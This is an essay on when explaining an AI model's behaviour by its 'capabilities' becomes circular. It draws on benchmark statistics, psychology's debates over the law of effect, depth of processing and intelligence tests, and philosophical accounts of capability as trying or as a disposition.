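# The circularity problem in measuring AI capability

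## What makes a capability explanation circular

Researchers often explain an AI system's behaviour by its capabilities, and they infer those capabilities from its behaviour. The explanation is circular when the same behaviour is used for both, because it then only restates what was observed. This matters outside philosophy. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' technical reports are full of claims about capabilities, and that regulators increasingly require capability assessments.

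Suppose a language model proves a set of hard theorems that other models fail to prove. A visitor asks why it succeeded, and a researcher answers that the model is good at mathematics. The visitor asks how the researcher knows. If the researcher's only evidence is the proofs, the visitor has learned nothing about why the model succeeded.

The proofs in this story are examples of performance, meaning what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions, such as a given prompt, time limit and set of tools. "Good at mathematics" is a claim about capability, meaning what a system could do across a range of conditions. Researchers do not observe capability directly. They infer it from performance or other evidence, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's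 false beliefs only because of how the question is worded. A language model that cannot answer such a test in the required format may still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms competence and performance.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. If the model could have proved one more theorem but offered a confident guess instead, a researcher would be wrong to attribute the failure to weak mathematics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but does it badly because it favours a certain gender or age group. Propensities carry the same risk of circularity as capabilities, since *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) and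 similar work propose using them to explain and predict what AI systems do. Saying that a model bluffs because it is prone to bluffing is circular in the same way as the answer about the proofs.

Most capability claims start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The MATH benchmark has 12,500 competition problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluation, that reading such a score as a capability is already an inference, usually an unstated one. For example, taking a plain average assumes that every question is equally informative.

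Some researchers replace the average with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model estimates from observed scores. In the simplest such model, each AI system has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to about 73%. The estimate of θ comes from the same right and wrong answers, so saying that a system has a high θ instead of saying that it is "good at mathematics" does not by itself explain those answers.

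### Three problems that share the name

Critics use the word "circular" for at least three different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

A capability explanation can be circular by definition, when the measure of capability is the same behaviour that the capability should explain. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a model's capability as its "consistent behavioral pattern" over groups of test questions that share similar conditions. The paper uses those groups to find better training data based on the model's failures, and the definition is adequate for that. But it makes the capability the same thing as the pattern, so the capability cannot be the reason for the pattern.

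*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) shows that circularity is hard to avoid even for researchers who are aware of it. The paper drops the word "intelligence", partly because it may lead to "tautological conclusions", and instead uses "capability", which it takes to mean what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This is clearer, but it makes capability the same thing as performance under the protocol, so capability cannot explain that performance. Researchers usually equate the two without saying so. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers implicitly treat having a capability as doing well on tasks of some particular type.

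Latent-variable models can also be circular, though less directly. When researchers estimate difficulty and ability together from only a table of successes and failures, a hard question is one that many systems fail, and an able system is one that passes questions other systems fail. Voudouris and colleagues call the resulting quantities circular for this reason.

A different problem, statistical overlap, can arise even when the definitions are sound, because some of the same data enters both sides of a comparison. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a case from neuroscience. Researchers record how strongly some neurons fire before and after a manipulation, then correlate the second reading with the change between the two. A neuron that happens to fire strongly in the second recording gets a high value on both variables, so chance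 alone pushes the correlation up. An AI researcher does much the same by correlating models' proof scores with overall capability scores that include the proof scores.

Selection can also create overlap. A researcher might look through fifty benchmarks, keep the ten that best track the behaviour of interest, and call their average "capability". Reporting that capability tracks the behaviour would then use the same data twice. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend fixing the criteria in advance, or choosing them on one part of the data and testing the prediction on another.

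The third problem develops over years. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) uses the term "circularity problem" for a feedback loop in which developers optimise systems for benchmarks while the field's idea of the capability narrows to what the benchmarks can detect. This differs from test questions leaking into training data, and from Goodhart's Law, which concerns a proxy that drifts away from a fixed target.

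### Any behaviour, or the very behaviour explained

Complaints about circularity often conflate the claim that measuring a capability requires observing some behaviour with the much stronger claim that it requires using the same behaviour the capability is supposed to explain.

Researchers today mostly rely on behaviour as evidence of capability, but that alone does not make their explanations circular. Suppose the researcher had told the visitor that the model also solves unfamiliar geometry problems, finds mistakes in other people's algebra and picks out which of two conjectures is false. This behaviour is separate from the proofs the visitor asked about, and it gives the visitor a reason to believe in a broader mathematical capability that could explain them. An explanation is circular only if the sole evidence for the capability is the behaviour it is meant to explain, as it would be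 if the researcher could point only to the proofs. An independent measure of capability therefore excludes that behaviour but can use any other.

The philosopher Karl Popper illustrated circular explanation with a well-known example, which Bamford (1989) quotes and criticizes in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*. Someone asks why the sea is so rough and is told that Neptune is angry. Asked for evidence of Neptune's anger, the speaker points to the rough sea. Popper called this explanation almost circular because the only evidence for it is the thing it explains. He required a good explanation to have other testable consequences.

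Bamford thinks Popper treated two faults, circularity and thin evidence, as one. In a circular proof, p supports q and q supports p. In the conversation about Neptune, the rough sea is offered as evidence of his anger, and the anger is offered as an explanation of the sea. This isn't a circular proof, because the anger isn't used as evidence that the sea is rough, which both speakers can already see. The correct explanation of the rough sea could be given in a conversation of the same form, so the fault must lie in the thin evidence rather than the form. A truly circular explanation has the form "a, because a". The evidence for it is usually fine, since everyone agrees that a is true, but it doesn't explain anything.

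A researcher might say that a model proved certain theorems because it is good at mathematics. If "good at mathematics" only means "proves theorems like these", the explanation repeats what it is supposed to explain, and further testing won't help. The researcher needs to give the claim a different meaning. If the phrase means something wider, the claim is a real hypothesis with very little support, and the researcher needs to collect more evidence. People call both explanations circular, which is probably harmless in ordinary usage as long as they remember that collecting data can fix only the second.

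An explanation can be good even when the thing it explains is part of the evidence for it. Lipton (2005), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the example of a galaxy moving away from the Earth. The galaxy's motion explains why its light is shifted towards the red, and the red-shift is an essential part of astronomers' evidence for the motion. Lipton calls this circularity "apparently benign" and thinks it is common in science. It is probably benign because a claim about the galaxy's motion has consequences beyond the colour of its light. Calling a model "good at mathematics" can explain its proofs in the same way if the claim has consequences beyond those proofs.

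An explanation can have independently testable consequences and still be circular if those consequences have no bearing on what it is meant to explain. Bamford gives the mock hypothesis that the sea is rough and was liked by Homer, as an explanation of why the sea is not smooth. One can test independently whether Homer liked the sea, but his liking it is irrelevant to why it is not smooth, and the rest of the hypothesis only restates that it is not. Similarly, suppose a researcher defines general capability as "proves hard theorems and translates French well", uses it to explain a model's proofs, and then confirms that the model translates French well. This is new evidence about the model, but it doesn't help explain the proofs unless there is some reason to think that whatever produces good translations also produces proofs.

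How different the other behaviour must be depends on what the visitor wants explained. If the question is why the model proved theorem 17, its success on the other theorems in the set is independent evidence, and "it is good at this kind of proof" is a modest but legitimate answer. If the question is why the model is good at this kind of proof, those other successes are part of what needs explaining, so they are no longer independent evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* defines a model f as having capability g over a domain A if f behaves approximately like g on the inputs in A. Under this definition, a claim about the whole of A covers more than any single success in A but no more than all of them together, so it cannot explain them as a group.

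Researchers can avoid circularity using only behavioural evidence, as a study by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shows. They wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that capability would hardly affect the answers. For each question, a language model estimated the range of a propensity, such as risk aversion, within which a system would answer correctly. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated each model's propensity from its right and wrong answers. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimation, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions. Describing a model as averse to risk therefore helped predict answers that were not used to measure its risk aversion, although the study does not establish what inside the models produces the tendency.

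### The overlap in numbers

To see statistical overlap in numbers, suppose many models take four tests, in proofs, translation, chess problems and image description, and the four scores have equal variance and are completely unrelated. An analyst adds up the scores, calls the sum general capability, and asks how well general capability explains the proof scores.

The total score A is the sum of B, the proof score, and C, the combined score on the other three tests. *Evidence that the human cell cycle is a series of uncoupled, memoryless phases*, a cell-biology paper in which the same problem arose, gives the derivation. Because B and C are independent, the covariance of B with A equals the variance of B. Dividing this by the standard deviations of A and B gives their correlation, 1 / √(1 + (σC/σB)²), where σB and σC are the standard deviations of B and C. With four equal tests, C has three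 times the variance of B, so the correlation is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5.

This example has no general capability, but the analyst finds a correlation of 0.5 and may report that general capability accounts for a quarter of the variation in proof scores (0.5 squared). That quarter comes from the proof score itself, which makes up one of the four equal shares of the total.

Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, shows that when questions are unrelated and have equal variance, the score on a group of questions correlates with the total score at the square root of the group's share of the questions. Evans checked this rule by simulating 5,000 people who gave random answers to twelve questions, divided into three groups of four. The rule predicts that each group will correlate with the total at √(4/12), or about 0.58. The simulated correlations were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, and the groups' correlations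 with one another were almost zero.

An analyst can remove the circularity by leaving the test being explained out of the total. In the example with four tests, this means correlating proofs with the sum of translation, chess and image description, and the correlation falls to zero. *Corrected item-total correlations (CITCs)* (2021), an entry in Evans's glossary, describes the procedure. Psychologists routinely use it for single questions but tend not to use it for groups of questions. Evans, who had always followed this custom, could find no good reason for it and suspected that it began when a popular statistics package made the correction easy for single questions.

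Scores on real tests usually do correlate with one another, and then the correction takes away less. The same arithmetic, applied to four tests of equal variance in which every pair has the same correlation, gives these values:

| Correlation between any two tests | One test with the total of all four | One test with the total of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
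| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

When a proof score is part of the total it is compared with, the overlap inflates the relation between them, most of all when the underlying relation is weak. Objecting to the overlap is therefore fair, but it doesn't show that the relation is an artefact. To show that, the objector would need to remove the proof score from the total and recompute the relation, which takes a minute.

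Leaving a test out of the total doesn't always remove the circularity. Suppose the analyst drops the proof test, but one of the remaining three contains the same theorems in different words, and models score identically on it. Proofs now correlate with the "independent" total at 1/√3, or 0.58, which is higher than the figure the correction was meant to remove. Somebody has to read the questions to find out that the two tests are the same. Small samples can also produce high correlations by chance. In simulations by Makin and Orban de Xivry, false positives from two unrelated variables measured on only 15 cases showed correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75, so a comparison of 15 models could produce a correlation that high even if the tests had no overlap.

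### Uses that circularity leaves intact

An overall score that fails as an explanation may still be a good summary. The total of the four tests is a compact record of how the models did. Each test correlates with that total, which is fine in a summary because a summary should reflect its inputs.

Benchmark scores can also still be used to rank systems. Voudouris and colleagues, who hold that capabilities are dispositions and that current benchmarks fail to measure them, concede that benchmark scores and latent-variable estimates are useful for comparing systems. They give the example of someone who tries to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. The person dips in several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands, gets a positive reaction from five of the eight indicators, and reports that the tea is at 62.5%. That figure is meaningless as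 a temperature, but hotter tea does set off more of the indicators, so counting reactions is a workable way to tell which of two cups is hotter, provided that both are tested with the same set.

Prediction doesn't require an explanation either. A model that has proved more hard theorems than other models will probably do better on new theorems of the same kind, whatever the reason, and a buyer choosing between models may not care why. New results also test the measure fairly, because it wasn't calculated from them. If the score also predicts success on tasks well outside the original set, it begins to provide the independent evidence that the researcher in the story lacked.

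An explanation can be wrong even when the predictions based on it are correct. If developers trained a model on close relatives of the problems in a mathematics test, the model would score well on the test and on further problems of that type. Someone who explained the test score by saying the model is good at mathematics would predict the later scores correctly, but the explanation could still be false.

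## How psychology dealt with the same problem

Psychologists have argued about circular explanation since at least the 1920s. Three of their disputes concerned the rewards that make animals learn, the kind of thinking that makes people remember words, and the ability that intelligence tests measure. In response to the charge of circularity, psychologists have repeatedly proposed the same few repairs: showing that the property used to explain behaviour also predicts it in a new situation, finding a separate measure of that property, or giving up the claim that it explains anything.

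### The law of effect

Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Thorndike did not want to rely on the animal's private feelings, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to attain or keep.

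Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that a critic could reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought the rewording a little unfair but the danger of circularity real. Researchers could usually tell whether something was satisfying only by running a learning experiment, and then they could not use the satisfaction to explain the learning. Thorndike's group had assumed that hearing the word "Right" or winning a little money was satisfying, without seriously trying to check this separately from the learning.

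Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) replied that the law had many difficulties but that circularity was not one of them. By then psychologists spoke of reinforcers, stimuli that strengthen the behaviour they follow. Meehl looked for a way to define reinforcers without mentioning learning and found none that worked. Researchers can't use pleasure as a criterion with rats. Defining reinforcers as stimuli that reduce a need would work in principle, but physiologists knew too little about needs. A physical property common to all rewards would also work, but to look for one, researchers must already be able to tell which things are rewards.

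The remaining option was to define a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, but this seemed to make the law of effect circular. Some change in stimulation follows everything an animal does. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, then every case of learning involves a reinforcer by definition, and no evidence could show the law to be wrong.

Meehl's solution starts with a Martian scientist who has never felt satisfaction and is watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after enough runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right twists the rat's body, brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and puts it in a knotty wood box with a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter much. The rat goes wherever they are, and without them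 it develops no preference.

The Martian now has a law about one response in one maze and can call the seeds a reinforcer, but the word adds nothing yet. The important step is to test whether the seeds also strengthen other responses that rats can learn, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. If they do, their effect in the maze has correctly predicted their effect elsewhere, and Meehl calls such a reinforcer trans-situational. He separates two general claims, a Weak Law of Effect (all reinforcers are trans-situational) and a Strong Law (nothing is learned without one).

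| Statement | Status | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze | Empirical | Rats learn the turn just as well without the seeds |
| A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens at least one learnable response | Definition | Nothing |
| Sunflower seeds strengthen every response a rat can learn | Empirical | Rats can learn some response, but not for seeds |
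| Weak Law: the same holds for every reinforcer | Empirical | Some reinforcer works for one learnable response and not for another |
| Strong Law: all learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer | Empirical, and in dispute in 1950 | Rats learn something with no such reinforcer present |

"The rat learned because of the seeds" now means more than "the rat learned because it learned". It means that seeds followed the response, that seeds strengthen rats' responses in general, and that this rat would not have learned in this setting without them. Any of these could be false. Meehl compares the explanation to telling someone that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side. That is a good answer even though it doesn't explain how springs work, and the law of effect likewise doesn't explain why seeds reinforce.

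The repair has limits, some of which Meehl points out. A very hungry cat probably can't learn to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food, even though cats can learn to carry things. Meehl treats this as an exception because eating the liver gets in the way. That is fair as long as the researcher has evidence of the interfering response other than the food's failure to work as a reward. Without such evidence, the explanation would be circular again.

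The Weak Law also concerns only whether a reinforcer works, not how well. But Hilgard and Marquis, whose textbook Meehl quotes, had complained specifically about the *strength* of reinforcement, which they said psychologists could define fully only by the amount of learning it produced. Meehl concedes that very few reinforcers, if any, would produce equal gains in every situation. The Weak Law would give little support to the claim that one rat learned twice as much as another because its reward was twice as strong. Meehl also admits that it would be hard to design an experiment that could refute the Strong Law until someone added amounts and times.

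### Depth of processing

In the early 1970s most psychologists pictured memory as a set of stores, with information passing from a short-term store to a long-term one. *Levels of Processing* (Craik and Lockhart, 1972) proposed instead that memory is a by-product of perception. In this account, people analyse a word's appearance, then its sound, then its meaning, and the deeper the analysis, the longer the memory lasts. "Depth" meant the degree of semantic or cognitive analysis.

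Three years later, Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, tested this idea in ten experiments. They acknowledged that without an independent index of depth, "any well-remembered event can too easily be labeled deeply processed". They tried using time as the index, reasoning that deeper analysis of the same kind of material should take longer, and recorded how quickly people answered questions about each word.

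In the basic design, a student heard a question, saw a word for a fifth of a second and pressed a key for yes or no. The question asked about the word's typeface, whether it rhymed with another word, or whether it fitted a category or a gap in a sentence. Most of the students did not know that a memory test would follow. In the first experiment, they later recognized fewer than 20% of the words after questions about appearance, and 96% after sentence questions when the word fitted the gap. In the second experiment, which used a harder test, students recognized 15% of the words after typeface questions and 81% after sentence questions when the answer was yes, and 19% and 49% when it was no. The third experiment found the same pattern when students had to recall the words unaided, and the fourth found it even when they knew about the test in advance.

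Deeper questions took longer to answer, so time at first looked like a good index of depth. But when Craik and Tulving split the second experiment's answers into fast and slow ones, slow answers led to hardly any better memory than fast answers to the same type of question. Fast sentence decisions took less time than slow typeface decisions and still produced far better recognition. The fifth experiment settled the matter. Students took about 1.7 seconds to match a word to a pattern of consonants and vowels and about 0.85 seconds to decide whether a word fitted a sentence, but they remembered the words from the sentence task better.

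This result helped the theory by showing that study time could not explain the effect, but it also took away the only independent measure of depth, as Craik and Tulving acknowledged.

Depth also failed to explain why people remembered words better after answering yes than after answering no, although both answers took equally long. Craik and Tulving suggested that a word forms a richer unit with a question it fits, and they began to use the term "elaboration". Their sixth experiment used questions such as "Taller than a man?", where a no gives as much information about the object as a yes. The gap disappeared, with students recalling 36% of the yes words and 39% of the no words. In the seventh experiment, longer and more detailed sentences improved recall, but only of words that fitted them.

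The last three experiments tested whether the original effect would go away under different conditions. Making typeface questions rare, so that they would stand out, did not help people remember the words those questions were about. A class of twelve students who had six seconds per word and knew a test was coming still showed the effect. So did students who could earn six cents for each typeface word they recognized and only one cent for each category word.

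The finding that people remember words better after thinking about their meaning is not circular, because the experimenters chose the questions before they saw anyone's memory scores. Circularity becomes a risk only when someone explains the finding by saying that the processing is deeper, and critics challenged that explanation. According to McMurray's *Depth of Processing* (1978), Nelson argued in 1977 that depth was scientifically meaningless without a suitable definition. Baddeley objected in 1978 that researchers had no independent way to measure depth, according to *Levels of processing*, a review by Ekuni, Vaz and Amodeo Bueno (2011). Baddeley and Eysenck also doubted that processing went through a fixed series of stages. If it did not, there would be no single order for an index to capture.

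Nelson's second complaint was that the framework implied that processing a word again at the same level should not improve memory, when Nelson's experiments showed that it did. This fits poorly with the first complaint, because a completely circular theory could not have been contradicted by an experiment. The idea of depth was probably too loose to explain memory in general but specific enough in places to make a prediction that turned out to be false.

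Several psychologists then looked for a replacement index. Seamon and Virostek had people rank thirteen tasks by depth, and found that the ranking correlated with how many words other people recalled after doing the tasks. As McMurray notes, the ranking was obtained independently of the memory scores. But Seamon and Virostek had told their raters that depth meant difficulty, so the ranking may have measured difficulty instead, and Craik and Tulving had already concluded that a task's difficulty does not determine how well people remember.

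McMurray tried the harder job of ranking tasks that all involve meaning. Twelve students compared nine such tasks, two at a time, and judged which took more conscious effort or attention. They agreed well, putting finding a similarity between two unrelated words at the top and deciding whether a word names something living at the bottom. McMurray then gave the tasks to 135 other students, and the rank correlation between the ratings and recall was only 0.38. The top-rated task came eighth out of nine for recall. McMurray blamed the words, which included "armadillo" and "henchman", because many students could not define them. This explanation could be tested, and with more familiar words the ratings did predict recall for most tasks.

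The relationship did not hold in the next two experiments. In the first recall experiment, students doing the lowest-rated tasks had spent 10 seconds on each word and the others 15 or 20, but one of the later experiments gave every task the same study time. The ratings may therefore have reflected study time, though it is hard to be sure because McMurray also changed the words and the students' instructions.

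Brain activity was another candidate for an index of depth. Ekuni and colleagues describe a 1994 scanning study by Kapur and others, in which part of the left prefrontal cortex was more active when people judged whether a word named something living than when they looked for the letter "a". This shows a physical difference between the tasks, but to serve as an index of depth, the activity would have to rank new tasks correctly before anyone tested what people remembered from them.

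Depth of processing also did not reliably predict memory in new situations. Morris, Bransford and Franks showed in 1977 that the advantage of thinking about a word's meaning depends on the memory test. If the test asks for words that rhyme with a cue, people do better after answering questions about rhyme than after questions about meaning. A "deep" task therefore does not beat a "shallow" one on every test, whereas sunflower seeds strengthen lever-pressing as well as right turns.

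Craik returned to the criticisms and the measurement of depth in *Levels of processing* (2002). In Ekuni and colleagues' summary of his reply, depth refers to the type of processing (physical, phonetic or semantic), and elaboration refers to how richly a person carries out any one type. The findings about rhyme tests complement the framework, because deeper processing leaves a memory that more cues can retrieve, provided the test suits it. This is reasonable, but McMurray had wanted a way to rank tasks of the same type, and sorting tasks by type does not provide one.

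The framework survived in a more modest form: Ekuni and colleagues report that researchers now use "levels of processing" mostly to make the general point that different kinds of processing lead to different levels of memory. Even Baddeley kept studying the effect. In *Is the Levels of Processing effect language-limited?*, Baddeley and Hitch (2017) used judgments of pleasantness to induce deep processing of visual material and found a consistent but modest effect, with a mean size of 0.5.

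### Intelligence as what the tests test

The United States Army tested its recruits' intelligence during the First World War, and the results led to a public quarrel. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six essays in 1922, according to the website History Matters. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that nobody had isolated intelligence the way people can isolate length, whether in a row of soldiers or a heap of bricks. He wrote that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers.

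In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Boring gave a definition that sounds purely circular: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He wrote the article before Lippmann's latest series appeared, so it was not a reply to that series.

Boring had a good reason for starting there. Psychologists had observed that people get very different scores, that they can't change their scores much by trying, and that a second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. This was evidence that the tests measured something stable, but not that they measured everything people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Boring would have preferred a more technical word. He meant the narrow definition to exclude the broader meaning "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

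Researchers could extend the narrow definition by using correlation. To find out whether some other ability involved intelligence, they would measure both in many people and correlate the results. Boring suggested that a correlation of 60% meant, roughly, that the ability was 60% intelligence and 40% something else. The usual method squares the correlation, which would make the share only 36%. Boring also took the correlations among different tests as a sign of a common factor, but the strategy of starting with a narrow definition does not depend on that interpretation.

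Applied consistently, the definition limited what psychologists could claim about intelligence. The army had found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which newspapers could present as a national disaster. Boring answered that the figure described only what the tests tested, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. He also refused to treat a rat's success in a maze as intelligence unless someone showed that the two were correlated.

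Boring did not always keep to this. When critics complained that the tests were unfair to slow, accurate workers, he replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. This answers the critics by making speed part of the definition. The army also had competent surgeons with low scores, and Boring inferred that they must have acquired their competence relatively late. Their records might have supported or contradicted this, but he cites none. He was now using a definition that had originally explained nothing to explain the surgeons' scores. Whether a test measures the property its name suggests is a further question, which Meehl and Lee Cronbach took up in 1955 under the name of construct validity.

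### What the repairs depend on

Applying a measure to a new situation tests it only if researchers can say beforehand which situations count. Meehl defined a learnable response as one that experience of any sort can strengthen, without mentioning reinforcers. If he had defined "learnable" as "trainable with food", the claim that food strengthens all learnable responses would have been true by definition, and no experiment with levers or marbles could have tested it.

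A separate index can also become circular. Craik and Lockhart noticed this in the theories they wanted to replace. Those theories distinguished memory stores by how long memories last, which was also what the stores were supposed to explain. Defenders could answer that the stores differed in other ways too, such as capacity. But estimates of short-term capacity ranged from two to four words in some experiments to twenty when the words formed a sentence. Defenders explained the range by saying that people hold a fixed number of "chunks", and Craik and Lockhart replied that it was difficult to say what a chunk was without looking at how much people remembered.

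The easiest way to remove the circularity is to stop claiming that reinforcement explains behaviour, and this can still leave room for discoveries. Skinner, whom Meehl quotes, saw no circularity in calling some stimuli reinforcing because they strengthen behaviour, and there is nothing wrong with classifying stimuli this way. Meehl compares it with defining force as whatever accelerates a mass. A physicist can't work out from that definition where forces will occur, and Oersted still had to discover that a wire carrying an electric current exerts one on a compass needle.

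## What kind of property a capability is

The best-known example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. In a mock examination, a would-be doctor is asked why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus applauds, and does so again when he prescribes the same enemas and purges for dropsy, asthma and the plague.

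Saying that a model solves hard problems because it is capable seems to have the same fault, but philosophers disagree about what the fault is. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects their complaints. Joseph Glanvill, in the seventeenth century, called this sort of answer "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is only the fact that opium reliably sends people to sleep, the answer is circular. The candidate could avoid the circularity by replying that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium that produces the sleep, but nobody knows anything else about this thing. Other critics object that the answer doesn't explain how opium works. Nicolas Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire as many faculties as it had effects, and researchers who posit a new capability for every new benchmark invite the same complaint.

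Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causes, and that the candidate's appeal to a dormitive virtue still gives a little. If opium were inert, and merchants selling it as a sleeping drug secretly gave a real sedative to every patient who took it, patients would fall asleep just as reliably, but the candidate's answer would be false because the cause would not be in the opium. The answer also implies that the next patient who takes opium should fall asleep too.

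A capability claim conveys the same two things. If a model proved a theorem because it is good at mathematics, the proof did not come from a hint in the prompt, a human operator or a lucky guess, and the model should be able to prove similar theorems tomorrow. How much this explains depends on the question. Taylor separates three forms of the dormitive virtue explanation, and each has a counterpart for language models:

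| What needs explaining | Opium | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern | Opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue | The model reliably proves theorems because it can prove theorems |
| One event | Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue | The model proved theorem 17 because it can prove theorems |
| A contrast | Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue | This model proved theorem 17 and an older one did not because only this one can prove such theorems |

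Taylor notes that most of the controversy is about explanations of the pattern, and that the other two forms are easier to accept. Even if the virtue is nothing more than the pattern, Laura's friends can learn from it that the opium, not the late hour, put her to sleep.

### Success when the model tries

Molière's candidate describes a virtue only by its effect. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to give a fuller account of capabilities. They start from a view that they think most AI researchers hold without stating it, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions, such as a particular prompt.

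Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success is not enough to show a capability. Their example is Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. Kevin may have seen all the vases before and memorized which was which, or he may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he hasn't shown that he can detect forgeries. Language models have done both. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. In another, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier model, did well on tests of logical inference mostly by following three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

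Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. In their account, a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that it was an attempt at X and not at something else. They don't mean that the model has a will.

An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the input. Suppose the model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. If the prompt instead tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will still answer 57 after 23 becomes 24, so it was not trying to add. If the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may also answer 57, but it will probably give a different number when the evaluator replaces the plus sign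 with the word "plus".

In a full evaluation, the evaluator chooses such a check in advance and asks many questions under several sets of conditions. The evaluator then discards the answers that were not attempts and sees whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any set of conditions.

This does let behaviour back into the definition, since the evaluator detects trying by watching outputs. But a model can show that it is trying without succeeding, because its answer has to change when the numbers change but doesn't have to be right. A model that sometimes makes mistakes when adding large numbers can still count as trying when it does. "It succeeds when it tries" could therefore be false, so an evaluator who finds it true has learned something.

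Careless evaluators can still make trying depend on success. Suppose a model always gives a sum that is one too high. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both checks. But Harding and Sharadin also hold that a model is not trying to do X if some other action explains its outputs better, and "adding the numbers and then adding one" explains these outputs better than "adding" does. If evaluators redescribe every consistent error as success at a different task, no model will ever count as trying and consistently failing, and the definition will have almost no content.

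Discarding answers is another weakness of the method. A model that is bad at arithmetic may answer 57 to one wording of a problem and 58 to another. The rewording check classes this as a failure to try, so the mistake never counts against the model. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate the problem when they warn against claiming an ability from a narrow range of questions on which a model tries. Evaluators who use their method should at least report how many answers they discarded.

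Harding and Sharadin also admit that behavioural checks cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may also change the task. They accept that researchers may have to look inside a model to find out what it is trying to do.

The definition also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Developers often train models on which answers people prefer, partly to make harmful answers rarer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly makes models try to give such answers less often, without changing how well they do when they try. But suppose the training worked perfectly, and no prompt could make the model try to write hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can no longer write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment requiring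 that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce a suitable output, which would make capability depend partly on propensity.

On this account, "it proved the theorem because it can" is a fair explanation of a single proof. The model tried, it succeeds when it tries, and the proof was not a coincidence. But the ability doesn't explain why the model succeeds when it tries, because succeeding when it tries is what having the ability means.

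### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues relate success to the demands of the task instead of to trying. They treat a capability as a disposition, a property concerning what something would do under certain conditions. Their standard example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it isn't breaking, because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object apparently never needs to behave in any particular way to have its dispositions. A model could then be good at mathematics before anyone had asked it a question. That would be impossible if a capability were only a regularity in the model's behaviour, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines it.

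Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the properties π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For a glass, v is breaking, π is mainly the force of the blow, and θ includes what the glass is made of. For mathematical capability, v is a correct answer, and π might include the number of digits or steps in a calculation. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes.

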